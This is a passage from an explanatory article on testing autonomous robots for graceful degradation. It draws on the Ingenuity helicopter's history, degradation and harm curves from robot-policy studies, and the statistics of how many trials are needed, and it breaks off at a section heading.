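# How to establish that autonomous robots degrade gracefully in unfamiliar, high-stakes conditions

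## What does graceful degradation mean for a robot, and what would count as showing it?

Graceful degradation means that as conditions worsen or parts fail, a machine or computer system loses performance gradually and stays safe for as long as possible. The opposite is a system that works normally up to some point and then fails suddenly or dangerously. Engineers were already studying graceful degradation in the 1970s, in computers that controlled aircraft. It now matters for autonomous robots, which choose at least some of their own actions and often work where nobody can take over in time. A robot that searches burning buildings or inspects pipes on the seabed will eventually meet conditions that its makers never tried. Whoever decides to send the robot wants to know beforehand how it will behave in those conditions, but evidence of this is hard to get.

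### The case of Ingenuity

NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity declined gradually under some stresses and abruptly under another. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built it, planned up to five test flights over 30 days. Ingenuity made 72 over almost three years, and the last, on 18 January 2024, broke all four rotor blades, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024).

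The first serious trouble came on the sixth flight, in May 2021. The helicopter estimated its motion from an inertial unit, which measures accelerations and rotations. Small measurement errors add up, so the software corrected the estimate 30 times a second using pictures of the ground. It predicted where rocks and ripples should appear at the time stamped on each picture, then compared the prediction with the picture. About 54 seconds into the flight, one picture went missing, and every later picture was stamped with the wrong time. The software then kept correcting errors that did not exist, and the helicopter swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees. It still landed safely, about five metres from its target. Håvard Grip, the chief pilot, wrote in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* that this was mainly because the designers had left the control system a wide margin for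 errors, including errors in timing, and because the software did not use the camera during the last part of every descent.

Winter brought a slower decline. From May 2022 the battery ran flat at night, and a circuit restarted the helicopter each morning after the sun had thawed it and charged the battery. The clock lost the time whenever the power failed, so engineers had to search for the radio signal around the predicted wake-up. Cold and dust grounded the helicopter for two months. It then made only short flights until January 2023, when it could again last through the night, as its chief engineer Travis Brown recounted in NASA's *Perseverance’s Four-Legged Companion is Ready*. Soon after the cold nights began, the sensor that measured the helicopter's tilt before take-off also failed, and engineers replaced its readings with somewhat less accurate ones from the inertial unit. The software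 patch had been ready since before the landing on Mars, Grip explained in NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction*.

Then Ingenuity reached a field of sand ripples. Its navigation needed visible features on the ground, and JPL had designed it for flat, pebbly terrain. Investigators described Flights 70 to 72 at a briefing in December 2024, reported by SpaceNews. On Flight 70 the navigation started having trouble, though no worse than on some earlier flights. On Flight 71 the trouble triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down with a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times what its designers had allowed for, but showed no visible damage. Flight 72 was a short hop to find the helicopter's location. Around 20 seconds after take-off, just as the descent began, the software could no longer find enough features to track, and a hard sideways landing followed. The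 investigators consider this the most likely account, but they could not rule out that fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 had weakened the blades.

A week after the crash, Grip said the helicopter had been more or less invincible until then (Wall, 2024, *It's sort of been invincible until this moment*). A long record of survival is evidence about the conditions in which the robot survived, and most of the 71 earlier flights took place over ground with plenty of rocks, so they contained very little information about sand.

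Whether the collapse was sudden also depends on what is measured. The blades broke in a single landing, but navigation had been getting worse for at least three flights. Someone who logged only safe landings would have seen a perfect record up to Flight 71 and missed the warning that the number of tracked features or the touchdown speed would have given.

### Neighbouring terms

Several terms are close in meaning to graceful degradation but describe different behavior. Suppose a tracked robot maps a building as it fills with smoke. The robot is robust if its maps are nearly as good in thick smoke as in clear air. It degrades gracefully if its maps become coarser and it moves more slowly as the smoke thickens, but it still keeps clear of people and stairwells. It is fail-safe if it stops in a harmless state when its camera becomes useless. It is fail-operational if it loses one of two cameras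 and continues the task with the other. It is resilient, in the sense of recovery, if its maps return to their original quality once the air clears.

One robot can have several of these properties at once, and the job determines which ones it needs. Fail-safe design assumes that a safe state exists and that the robot can reach it. A tracked robot can usually halt, although halting in the only stairwell may block people trying to get out. A helicopter in mid-air has no equivalent of halting and has to land, which is itself a demanding manoeuvre.

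Writers define these terms differently. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) defines resilience as reliable performance across a wide range of changing and uncertain environments, which is closer to robustness as described above. So a manufacturer's statement that a robot is "resilient" means little unless the reader knows which behaviour the manufacturer measured.

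### Where the idea comes from

The older engineering literature on fault tolerance mostly classified systems as either working or failed. John Meyer, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, found this too coarse for the aircraft control computers that NASA was funding in the 1970s. If those computers lost some computing power to faults, they could drop tasks, starting with the least critical, and so deliver many levels of service between working and failed.

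His example in Meyer (1992), in *Performability*, is a telephone exchange. Let Y be the fraction of calls that it handles during a busy period, and let failure mean that the fraction falls below some threshold, say 90%. A conventional performance measure gives the expected value of Y on condition that nothing is broken. A conventional reliability measure gives the probability that Y never drops below the threshold. Now suppose a fault cuts the fraction from 99% to 93%. The performance measure leaves the case out, because something is broken, and the reliability measure counts it as a success. Neither registers the loss. Meyer's remedy, which he named performability, is to work with the whole probability distribution over levels of accomplishment. For any set B of such levels,

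Perf(B) = P(Y ∈ B),

the probability that the system performs at a level in B. For the mapping robot, B might be "maps at least 70% of the rooms".

This gives gradual loss an exact meaning. But Meyer's definition covers the machine together with its environment, including its workload and any external faults, so the probabilities hold only for an environment that somebody has modelled, and no such model exists for conditions that nobody has met.

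*Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) describes an ordered set of specifications called a relaxation lattice. Each specification goes with a set of constraints that the program can satisfy in its current environment. While the strongest set holds, the program must show its preferred behaviour. When the environment makes that impossible, a weaker set applies, and the program may also do certain things that its designers do not want but will tolerate. Because the order is a lattice, a robot that has lost its camera and one that has lost its radio can fall to different weaker specifications, neither ranked above the other.

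This gives a tester a standard to check against at every level. Because someone wrote down beforehand what counts as acceptable, the claim that the robot got worse but stayed acceptable can turn out to be false. Chu, Koe and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*, build on a similar idea for machines that act in the physical world. They treat degradation as a temporary weakening of requirements and recovery as their restoration. On this view, a robot that drops to a lower level and stays there after conditions improve has degraded as its designers wanted but failed to recover.

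A written specification still rests on assumptions about what can go wrong. Fault-tolerant systems typically assume a maximum number of simultaneous failures, but Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) point out that the actual number is sometimes higher. They propose complementing fault tolerance with graceful degradation, which specifies what the system should still do when that assumption fails. For robots, *Robust degradation and enhancement of robot mission behaviour in unpredictable environments* (2015) proposes a version of this that uses a stack of models of the world. The model with the strongest assumptions gives the strongest guarantees, and if the world violates those assumptions, the robot falls back on a model that assumes less and guarantees less. The paper acknowledges that this approach has a limit, since no plan can guarantee anything in a world where everything may go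 wrong.

In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), David Woods of Ohio State University starts where such models no longer apply. He defines brittleness as a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system past its boundaries, and graceful extensibility as the ability to stretch beyond them by drawing on new resources and new ways of working. One of his examples is a hospital emergency department that reorganises itself after a mass-casualty event. Extensibility concerns what a system can still draw on when the plan no longer fits, whereas degradation in the older sense concerns how it loses what it had.

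Woods also proposes measuring saturation, which is how much of its capacity to respond a system has already used up on current events. A robot can be close to collapse while its results still look fine. Saturation describes Ingenuity's sixth flight fairly well. The flight succeeded, but large control inputs and spikes in power use showed that the helicopter was using margin it had never needed before.

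It is less clear how far the rest of the theory applies to robots, because its support comes mainly from case studies of settings such as hospitals, spaceflight and military organisations, where people do the adapting. Woods's *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* makes a related point about autonomous machines: systems are more brittle as designed than those responsible for them realise, and they fail less often than they otherwise would because people fill the gaps. During Ingenuity's winter, for example, the revival circuit was on board, but engineers on Earth wrote the patch, searched for the radio signal and shortened the flights. The helicopter and its team together degraded gracefully, but that does not show how the helicopter would have done alone, which is what matters for a robot that has to work out of contact. Any claim of graceful degradation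 therefore has to state whether the system includes the people.

### Two kinds of unfamiliar condition

A robot's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its engineers intend it to work. For Ingenuity's navigation system, this was in effect well-textured and fairly level ground. After the crash, NASA said the system "was not designed for" the relatively featureless terrain. Distribution shift is a statistical term for a difference between the conditions on which engineers trained or tuned a system and those in which it now operates.

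Leaving the design domain often coincides with a large shift from training conditions, but not always. A delivery robot whose design domain includes rain may have seen almost no rain during training, so a wet day is a large shift inside the domain. Conversely, Ingenuity flew outside its design domain, in a season far colder than the spring JPL had built it for, and survived. Designers no longer vouch for a robot once it leaves its design domain, but that alone doesn't show how badly it will perform.

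A more useful distinction for testers is why a condition is unfamiliar. Sometimes a known factor has gone beyond the tested range. The JPL team knew that the navigation system depended on surface texture, but the sand had less texture than the system could use. Testers can make a known factor more severe step by step and watch what happens. They still won't be certain what happens beyond the last step or when factors combine. Grip thought that steep slopes might have contributed to the crash along with the bland surface, and a test that varies one factor at a time can miss a combined effect.

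At other times the condition involves a factor that nobody listed, so the test has no parameter for it that could be increased. Mullins and colleagues ran 40,000 simulated scenarios for their underwater vehicle, ten times each. They varied the start time and the positions of an obstacle and a forbidden zone, and they modelled disturbances from ocean currents and navigation drift. None of these 400,000 missions contains a drifting fishing net, and more runs of the same simulation would not add one.

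Testers can learn something about how a robot will handle factors they haven't listed. Many different causes reach a robot's software through the same few effects, such as a late, missing or noisy measurement, and testers can impose those effects without knowing the cause. The vulnerability to faulty timestamps on Flight Six came to light only during the flight, but the helicopter survived partly because its designers had allowed for timing errors in general. Imposing effects directly is probably the best available answer to the problem of unlisted factors, but it is a partial one, because the next surprise may act through an effect nobody thought to impose.

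### Three claims in one

A robot degrades gracefully only if its performance falls slowly as conditions worsen, it detects the decline, and it then acts safely. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence, because any one can hold without the others.

Slow decline is a claim about outcomes across a range of conditions. To support it, testers make a condition harder in steps and record the results at each step, which yields a degradation curve. One score is rarely enough, because measuring mission success alone would make an unsafe run look successful if the vehicle completed its mission. Mullins and colleagues score the mission and its safety separately. They ran one scenario three times, changing only the random noise. The vehicle succeeded at everything in one run, stayed safe but failed its mission in another, and completed its mission but broke a safety rule in the third. Its planning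 software didn't account for errors in its position estimate, so even small errors could send it through a forbidden zone.

Detection means that the robot's internal signals match its actual state. *Providing Graceful Degradation* (Blackwell, 2000) describes a simple early example, a robot reasoning system in which every geometric calculation can return "unknown" as a valid answer. A missing fact affects only the conclusions that depend on it, the rest of the reasoning continues, and the system can notify an operator that it lacks information. A rival design that Blackwell examined worked out positions through chains of relationships and could not continue if any link was missing. Blackwell's system handles an easy version of the problem, though, because it is obvious when a fact is missing. On Flight Six, the pictures arrived on schedule and looked normal, and only their timestamps were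 wrong. Evidence for detection has to include cases like this, where the data are present but misleading, and it has to count false alarms as well as misses. Later sections cover the runtime monitors that perform detection.

Safe response means that the fallback works in the conditions that make it necessary. On Flight 71, the helicopter detected its navigation trouble and made an emergency landing. But a gentle landing requires a good estimate of sideways speed, and the navigation trouble had also made that estimate poor. The same landing routine would have gone well in a test over pebbles, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

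Strength in one of the three can partly make up for weakness in another. A robot whose performance collapses suddenly may still be acceptable if it reliably detects when it is close to that point and has somewhere safe to stop, although it is then fail-safe more than gracefully degrading. This works badly for a robot that has to keep going, such as an aircraft or a machine on which a trapped person depends. Detection is still necessary when performance declines slowly, and it can be harder because no single step looks alarming and operators get used to each new level.

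### Why high stakes change the question

Most reports of robot performance give an average, such as the share of tasks completed. Where a failure can kill someone or end a mission, the robot with the best average can be the wrong choice.

Two imaginary robots work in thick smoke. Robot A does 90% of its job on every mission. Robot B does the whole job on 92 missions out of 100 and collapses on the other eight, achieving nothing. B has the better average, 92% against 90%, but on Meyer's measure A has the higher probability of doing at least 80% of the job, 1 against 0.92. Meyer also kept the probability of each outcome separate from its worth, which is useful here because a collapse puts people in danger. If each percentage point of the job is worth one unit and a collapse is worth −1,000, A averages 90 units per mission and B averages 92 − 80 = 12.

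B would be as good as A if it collapsed on roughly one mission in 110. If p is the probability of collapse, B's worth is 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, which equals 90 when p is about 0.009. If a collapse loses 100,000 units instead, B can collapse on only about one mission in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but in general, the worse the worst outcome is, the rarer it has to be, and the less a tester can learn about it from a typical run. Even Ingenuity, which flew far more often than planned, made only 72 flights.

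## How is the decline measured, and how many trials does it take?

Drawing a degradation curve is simple. Running enough trials to trust it is much harder, especially where failures are rare and each one matters.

### Building a degradation curve

Testers choose one factor, such as camera blur, and a scale for measuring it. They then set the severity levels, preferably before they see how the robot performs, because levels picked afterwards can make almost any decline look gentle. The robot attempts the same tasks from the same starting points at each level, and the testers plot its success rate.

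In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure in a simulated kitchen. They tested GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model (a large learned policy that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements). They began with 16 household tasks and kept the four in which the robot succeeded in at least 12 of 20 trials under normal conditions: putting a pan in the sink to soak, rinsing the basin, stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce. A robot that already fails under normal conditions can't get much worse, so its curve would be flat and meaningless. The researchers did not further test two other models, one of which succeeded once in 40 attempts and the other twice. Because of this screening, the curves describe only tasks the robot could already do fairly well.

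The team then altered one factor at a time, at three levels each. They dimmed the lights to 80, 60 and 40% of normal, turned the external camera by up to 2, 6 and 10 degrees, shifted the robot's starting position by increasingly large random amounts, and blurred the images with progressively wider filters. They set the levels by inspecting images and starting positions, without running the robot's policy. The levels rank conditions only within each factor, so level 2 blur and level 2 dimming are not comparable. A steeper curve for blur therefore does not by itself show that blur is the greater danger in a real kitchen, which also depends on how much blur and darkness the robot is likely to meet.

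Each run in altered conditions had a twin in clean conditions. The twins shared the task, the position of every object and the random seed behind the policy's chance elements, so the altered factor was the only planned difference between them. For factor p at severity s, the decline is

ΔSR(p, s) = SR(clean) − SR(p, s),

where SR is the success rate. With 20 starting situations for each of four tasks, every condition had 80 pairs, and the whole study took 1,040 runs. To see how far chance might have moved each result, the researchers used a bootstrap. They drew pairs at random from the ones they had, allowing repeats, recalculated the drop, and did this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the recalculated drops forms the interval.

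The clean success rate was 73.8%. The table gives the drop from that rate in percentage points, with the 95% interval in brackets, as Wang and colleagues reported them.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 18.8 (6.3 to 31.3) | 51.3 (38.8 to 63.8) | 73.8 (63.8 to 82.5) |
| Starting position | 7.5 (−3.8 to 18.8) | 15.0 (3.8 to 26.3) | 26.3 (15.0 to 36.3) |
| Camera angle | 0.0 (−6.3 to 7.5) | 18.8 (6.3 to 31.3) | 13.8 (2.5 to 25.0) |
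| Lighting | 1.2 (−7.5 to 10.0) | −2.5 (−11.2 to 6.2) | 2.5 (−7.5 to 12.5) |

Blur lowered the success rate from 73.8% to 55%, then 22.5%, then zero. Shifting the starting position caused a slower decline that varied by task. At the three levels of shift, basin rinsing lost 25, 40 and 55 percentage points, while the pan task lost 5, 20 and 5. Lighting made no clear difference, but the intervals are wide enough that the dimmest level could be lowering the success rate by as much as 12 points. Eighty pairs are too few to tell a harmless condition from a moderately harmful one.

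The robot did slightly better with the camera turned by up to 10 degrees than by up to 6. The researchers take this as a sign that a more severe change does not always worsen performance. That may be true, but the difference is five percentage points, or four runs out of 80, and chance could easily account for it.

### What matched trials add

Matching reveals changes that the success rate hides. At the mildest camera level, the success rate stayed the same, but 8 of the 80 pairs changed outcome, four from success to failure and four from failure to success. The robot was probably close to the line between success and failure in all eight, so a tiny change in what it saw was enough to change the result. The four new successes therefore don't show that turning the camera helped, and a different random seed might have flipped a similar number. For someone deciding whether to rely on the robot,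 it is useful to know that about a tenth of its results depend on a camera angle of two degrees or less.

Matching also makes small declines easier to detect. Suppose there are N pairs, a share c of them change outcome, and the drop is Δ. The standard error of the drop, which is its typical chance variation, is then roughly

√((c − Δ²) / N).

At the mildest camera level, c is 0.1 and Δ is zero, so the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. If the 80 clean runs had not been matched with the 80 altered runs, the standard error would have been about 7 points, and cutting it to 3.5 would have taken four times as many runs. Matching helps most at the mild end of the curve, where the first signs of decline are easy to miss. At the middle level of blur, 47 of the 80 pairs changed outcome, and matching reduces the standard error only from about 6.8 points to 6.4.

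Paired trials never match this closely outside simulation. Testers can send a real robot along the same route from the same starting point, but they cannot fill a corridor with exactly the same smoke twice.

Testers can also learn more from each trial by recording how far the robot got. Wang and colleagues divided each task into two or three milestones, such as turning on the tap. Under the heaviest blur, all 59 runs that had succeeded in clean conditions failed before reaching even the first milestone. Light blur and turning the camera by up to 6 degrees both lowered the overall success rate by 18.8 points, but 36% of the newly failed runs (8 of 22) ended before the first milestone under light blur, against 19% (4 of 21) with the camera turned. With so few runs, the contrast is suggestive at best. Still, partial progress is closer to Meyer's idea of many levels of accomplishment than a bare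 success rate is, and recording it requires no additional runs.

### A smooth decline and an abrupt one

*CAP* (2026), a study of a walking humanoid, compares two controllers whose curves have very different shapes. The robot, a Unitree G1, views the ground ahead through a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in the picture. When the depth picture deteriorates, a hard-switching controller keeps using it until an error score crosses a threshold, then walks blind, using only measurements of the robot's joints and body motion. *CAP*'s own controller instead reconstructs a clean depth picture from the corrupted one and always combines the result with the body measurements.

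The researchers degraded the depth images in eight stages, from normal sensor noise to severe failure, on simulated stairs, platforms, gaps and hurdles. On the three obstacles that a robot has to see in advance, the hard-switching controller's success rate dropped abruptly when it switched to blind walking, while the fused controller's declined smoothly. Averaged over all four terrains, the hard-switching controller's success rate fell from 93.6% with clean images to 20.1% with heavily corrupted ones, and the fused controller's fell from 99.6% to 97.9%.

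The hard-switching robot still climbed stairs in 80.6% of trials but never got past a platform, gap or hurdle. A reader who saw only the 20.1% average across the four terrains might think the robot performed poorly on all of them.

The comparison was also uneven. The fused controller had trained on corrupted pictures, the hard-switching one only with ordinary sensor noise. *CAP* includes a fairer test in its appendix, in which a hard-switching controller of the same size also trained on corrupted pictures. On a slightly different set of terrains, that version scored 98.0% with normal pictures, 91.9% under light corruption and 86.3% under heavy corruption, against 99.4%, 98.7% and 97.6% for the fused controller. The fused design still did better, but the hard-switching controller's success now fell gradually. The retrained version also used blind walking less than 1% of the time, because the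 researchers chose its switching threshold for the best overall success and the best value was the highest they tried. Much of the original collapse therefore came from the controller's training and how readily it switched, so the first comparison alone does not show that switching designs must fail suddenly.

The smooth curve shows only how the fused controller handles familiar corruptions. The sweep used the same five types as training, including random noise, blocked patches and the loss of whole frames, at severities within the training range. It also tested the most severe corruptions only on stairs, where a robot can manage without sight. On the real robot, with part of the camera's view blocked, the controller succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. With the camera fully covered, it climbed the stairs in all five trials but failed all fifteen on a platform, a gap and mixed terrain. Success on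 those terrains therefore drops steeply somewhere between a partly blocked camera and a covered one, and the smooth part of the curve does not show this drop.

### What an average hides

The table compares the success rates, in percent, of two invented robots to show how much a single summary can leave out. Each robot attempts the same task 100 times at five severities.

| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Average |
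|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 95 | 90 | 80 | 65 | 50 | 76 |
| Robot B | 99 | 99 | 98 | 78 | 6 | 76 |

A and B have the same average, but A declines gradually while B collapses. If the testers had stopped at severity 3, they would have preferred B and had no reason to suspect a problem.

Other summaries do distinguish A from B, but choosing between them requires a judgement about what matters. One is the largest drop between neighbouring levels, which is 15 points for A and 72 for B and so reflects B's collapse. But this measure depends on how the levels are spaced. If the testers had added three levels between severities 4 and 5, B's largest drop might have been much smaller, with no change in the robot. Another is the highest severity at which the robot still succeeds in at least 90% of trials. B does better on this measure, reaching severity 3 to A's 2, but the measure is sensible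 only if people can keep the robot out of bad conditions.

A plain average also treats all five severities as equally common. Suppose 50% of missions are at severity 1, 30% at severity 2, 15% at severity 3, 4% at severity 4 and 1% at severity 5. A's expected success rate is then about 90% and B's about 97%. Weighting by frequency is right for familiar work, because the weights reflect the conditions the robot will meet. But nobody knows the weights for unfamiliar conditions, and B's advantage depends on severity 5 staying rare. Readers can apply their own weights if the report includes the whole curve.

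### Scoring harm separately

A success rate does not distinguish between kinds of failure. Suppose robots A and B each fail in 120 of the 500 trials, and all of A's failures are controlled stops while all of B's are collisions. If a success scores 1, a stop 0 and a collision −10, A averages 0.76 per trial and B averages 0.76 − 2.4 = −1.64.

The ranking reverses if A collides whenever it fails and B stops instead. A then has five collisions per hundred trials even at the mildest severity, while B has none at any severity. B still loses its ability to do the task very suddenly, but its safety does not decline. Evaluators can learn little about danger from the shape of the success curve unless they also record what happened in each failure.

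So testers need a second curve, the harm curve, which plots the share of trials that end in a harmful event at the same severities as the first. In the original version of the example, B's harm curve runs 1, 1, 2, 22 and 94% while A's stays at zero. It is better to keep the two curves separate than to merge them into one score, because the score would depend on how much weight a collision gets, and people disagree about that. A hospital and a mining company, for example, can reasonably choose different robots from the same two curves.

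A stop can be harmful, as when the tracked robot halts in the only stairwell, so testers have to check what followed before they classify a failure. Many robot studies don't separate harmless failures from harmful ones. In the simulated trials of *CAP*, a run counted as a failure if the robot ran out of time, strayed more than 0.75 metres sideways or collapsed. The published success rates combine these outcomes, although running out of time and falling over are very different events for a humanoid walking near people.

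### Large gains on a small base

Improvements are often easier to advertise as percentages of the old result than as plain differences. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) simulates robots whose joints respond weakly to commands. Each joint has a health value between 0 and 1 that multiplies the commanded movement, so a joint at 0.3 carries out only 30% of the command. The method estimates each joint's health from the robot's recent movements and feeds the estimates to the policy, which can then rely more on the healthy joints.

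Zhang and colleagues report a 928% gain for Cassie, a two-legged robot, with six to eight of its twelve joints degraded. The gain is in return, the total reward a robot collects during a run, which rose from 3.94 with the ordinary controller to 40.50. As they point out, the percentage is large mainly because the starting return was so low. Had the ordinary controller scored 20, the same final return would have been a gain of about 103%. They do not state what an undamaged Cassie scores, so a reader cannot tell whether 40.50 means walking almost normally or staying upright a little longer before falling.

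Relative gains can also create a false trend, because a shrinking baseline raises the ratio even if the absolute benefit stays the same. As more of Cassie's joints degraded, the baseline shrank and the reported gain rose from 42% to 139% to 928%, so those figures alone don't show that the method works best on the most badly damaged robots. For a simulated robot arm, the researchers instead reported the gain in percentage points of success, and it fell slightly as damage increased, from 12.3 to 11.6 to 10.8. Success at stacking cubes, one of the arm's tasks, more than doubled from 12.2% to 27.4%, but the arm still failed nearly three times out of four.

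There is fairly good evidence that the method helps in simulation. It beat the ordinary controller in 84% of the damage conditions for Cassie, and it also did better than a controller trained on the same damage without the health estimates. But graceful degradation is about how much of its normal performance a robot keeps, and measuring that requires absolute scores for both the damaged and undamaged robot.

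### How many trials are enough?

Every point on a curve is an estimate, and small samples leave a lot of room for error. GR00T N1.5 stacked the bowls in 16 of 20 clean attempts, and Wang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 58 to 92% for its true success rate. With 20 trials per level, testers could see that robots A and B differ at severity 5, where the rates are 50 and 6%, but probably not at severity 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 90 and 80%, they need about 200 unmatched trials per robot at each severity level, or about 1,000 per robot for five levels.

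The harm curve is more demanding, because the rates that matter are close to zero. Often the testers see no harmful failure at all and want to know how much this proves. Suppose that the true failure rate is p and that trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 5%, the chance of 59 failure-free trials is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A robot that fails 5% of the time or more would therefore rarely get through 59 trials unscathed, and testers who see it happen can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. In general they need (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which gives

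n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 failure-free trials, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. For a small failure rate p, the number of trials needed is close to 3/p, so showing that the rate is below a limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many trials.

These numbers apply only if no trial fails. If the testers allow for one failure, they need 93 trials instead of 59 for the 5% claim, and 473 instead of 299 for the 1% claim. Before testing starts, they also have to decide how many failures to allow. If a team instead restarts the count after every failure, and its repairs change nothing, a robot with a true failure rate of 5% has a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-trial test on any one attempt, but about a 22% chance of passing at least once in five. Reporting only the final run of successes would make the robot look much safer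 than it is.

Trials with physical robots usually fall far short of such numbers. The humanoid in *CAP* succeeded in all five trials on each of several terrains. By the same formula, five failure-free trials show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 45%, so a robot that fails a third of the time could still have a perfect record over five trials. This is not a criticism of *CAP*, which set out to show that a controller trained in simulation also works on hardware.

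The trials must also be independent. If a robot climbs the same staircase forty times and the steps happen to suit it, all forty results will be too good for the same reason. Similarly, the kitchen study's 1,040 runs started from 80 situations in four tasks. They can support a fairly precise statement about those four tasks, but almost no conclusions about other tasks.

### Conditions multiply

A curve for one factor doesn't show what happens when several things go wrong at once. If ten factors each have five levels, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one minute per trial, running each combination once would take more than 18 years. Supporting even the 5% claim for every combination would take 59 trials each, or about 576 million in total.

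Ten factors is a low count for a robot that works outdoors. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists at least nine for weather alone, including illumination, wind and sun angle, as well as terrain, bystanders, adversaries and teammates. It puts the possible conditions and scenarios at "billions to trillions of combinations". It also warns that repeating identical conditions measures the system's variability but not how it performs across the conditions it could meet. For example, a thousand trials in clear air would not show how the robot performs in smoke.

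Testers can run fewer trials by leaving out some combinations. If they change one factor at a time, ten factors at five levels need only 41 settings: the normal one, plus four others for each factor. The kitchen study worked this way, but this method misses every combined effect. With roughly the same effort, testers can do better by changing all the factors at once, in a pattern that includes every pair of levels. Each trial covers 45 of the 1,125 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen trials can include them all. The Department of Defense recommends this general approach, known as design of experiments, to get the most information from each test. Such a plan can reveal that dim light and a sloping floor cause trouble together, but it will often miss trouble that requires three factors at once. And because each pair may appear only once or twice, the plan can find a frequent failure but cannot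 show that failures are rare. Testers can also use early results to decide where to test next, or run most of the combinations in simulation.

Random sampling gets around the multiplication, but only in a limited sense. If testers draw 299 conditions at random from some mix and the robot never fails, they can say with 95% confidence that it fails in less than 1% of that mix, however many factors are involved. But this bounds only the average failure rate over the mix, which can conceal a condition in which the robot always fails. If such a condition makes up 0.5% of the mix, the chance that it never comes up in 299 draws is 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%. If the testers miss it and the robot then goes to a place where the condition occurs in one mission out of five, the robot will fail at least 20% of the time there, even though the claim of less than 1% is still correct for the mix they sampled.

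Ingenuity's record has the same weakness. By the formula, its 71 flights without a wreck give 95% confidence in a loss rate below about 4% per flight. That figure would have been of little use over the sand ripples, because the flights were not a random sample of Martian terrain and the helicopter was no longer in its original condition by the end. The formula can't correct for either problem because it takes the sample as given. For a robot headed for unfamiliar conditions, the number of trials the formula requires is best read as a minimum. That many would be enough if the test conditions were right, but the claim is weaker if they were not.

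### Mileage and growth curves

Real operation supplies the right mix of conditions by itself, but logging enough of it to establish safety can take decades. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued in 2016 that test driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars in a reasonable time. Human drivers in the United States have very roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Under the zero-failure bound, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse. A hundred cars that each drive 100,000 miles a year would need 30 years.

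Commercial driverless fleets have since grown well beyond a hundred test cars, so the obstacle is smaller for cars than it was. But their miles are evidence about the roads and weather the fleets drove in, and miles from a city with dry winters are weak evidence about driving on ice. Most other robots will never travel nearly as far. A few dozen machines that enter burning buildings a few times a year will not complete thousands of missions before someone has to decide whether to use them.

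One partial remedy is to count less serious, more frequent events, such as near misses or hard landings. If the counted event occurs once per thousand hours instead of once per million, testers need a thousandth of the test hours. This helps only if the lesser events have the same causes as the serious ones. Counts of hard braking, for example, can mislead, because a car that brakes hard too often may just be overcautious, while one that never does may be failing to detect pedestrians.

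Long campaigns bring another difficulty, which is that the robot changes along the way. Engineers fix the faults they find, and a trial of last year's software is weak evidence about this year's. Reliability growth curves take this improvement into account. Engineers record each failure during testing and plot the running total against test time. A common model is

N(t) = λt^β,

where N(t) is the expected number of failures up to time t, and λ and β are constants that the engineers estimate from the data. If β is below 1, failures are becoming rarer. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, a robot has 10 failures in its first 100 hours, 20 in its first 400 and 40 in its first 1,600. The failure rate at any moment is the slope of the curve, λβt^(β−1). It works out at one failure every 20 hours at hour 100, and one every 80 hours at hour 1,600. If the trend continued, the robot would reach one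 failure every 800 hours after 160,000 hours of testing and fixing. A programme manager could learn from this that the present rate of progress will never be enough.

The Department of Defense suggests such curves for autonomous systems, with separate counts for major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions. It also warns that the curves can be misleading, because engineers may choose an unsuitable model or estimate its constants badly, and because simple models may not suit complex systems. The most serious warning for graceful degradation is that "most models do not account for environmental changes."

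Suppose a team tests its robot in smoke for the first 400 hours and in clear air after that. Failures become rarer and the curve suggests that the robot is improving, even if nobody has improved anything. If the team starts in clear air and moves to smoke, the harder conditions can hide real improvements. Even when conditions stay constant, the forecast applies only to those conditions. A robot can become steadily more reliable in ordinary use while remaining just as fragile at severity 5, because engineers fix the faults they see and ordinary use rarely exposes the others.

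A team can check whether software updates improve performance in the hardest conditions, or only where the robot already did well, by running every major version through the same set of severe conditions and comparing the degradation curves. This is expensive because each version needs its own trials at each severity. The set also becomes somewhat less useful over time as engineers learn its conditions and tune the robot to pass.

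## What can controlled laboratory and benchmark tests show?

The RoboCasa-Shift kitchen study was a controlled test that changed one condition at a time. Engineers have long tested emergency-response robots this way on physical courses, and researchers now apply the same method to learned policies (trained models that turn sensor readings into actions), mostly in simulation.

### Standard courses for response robots

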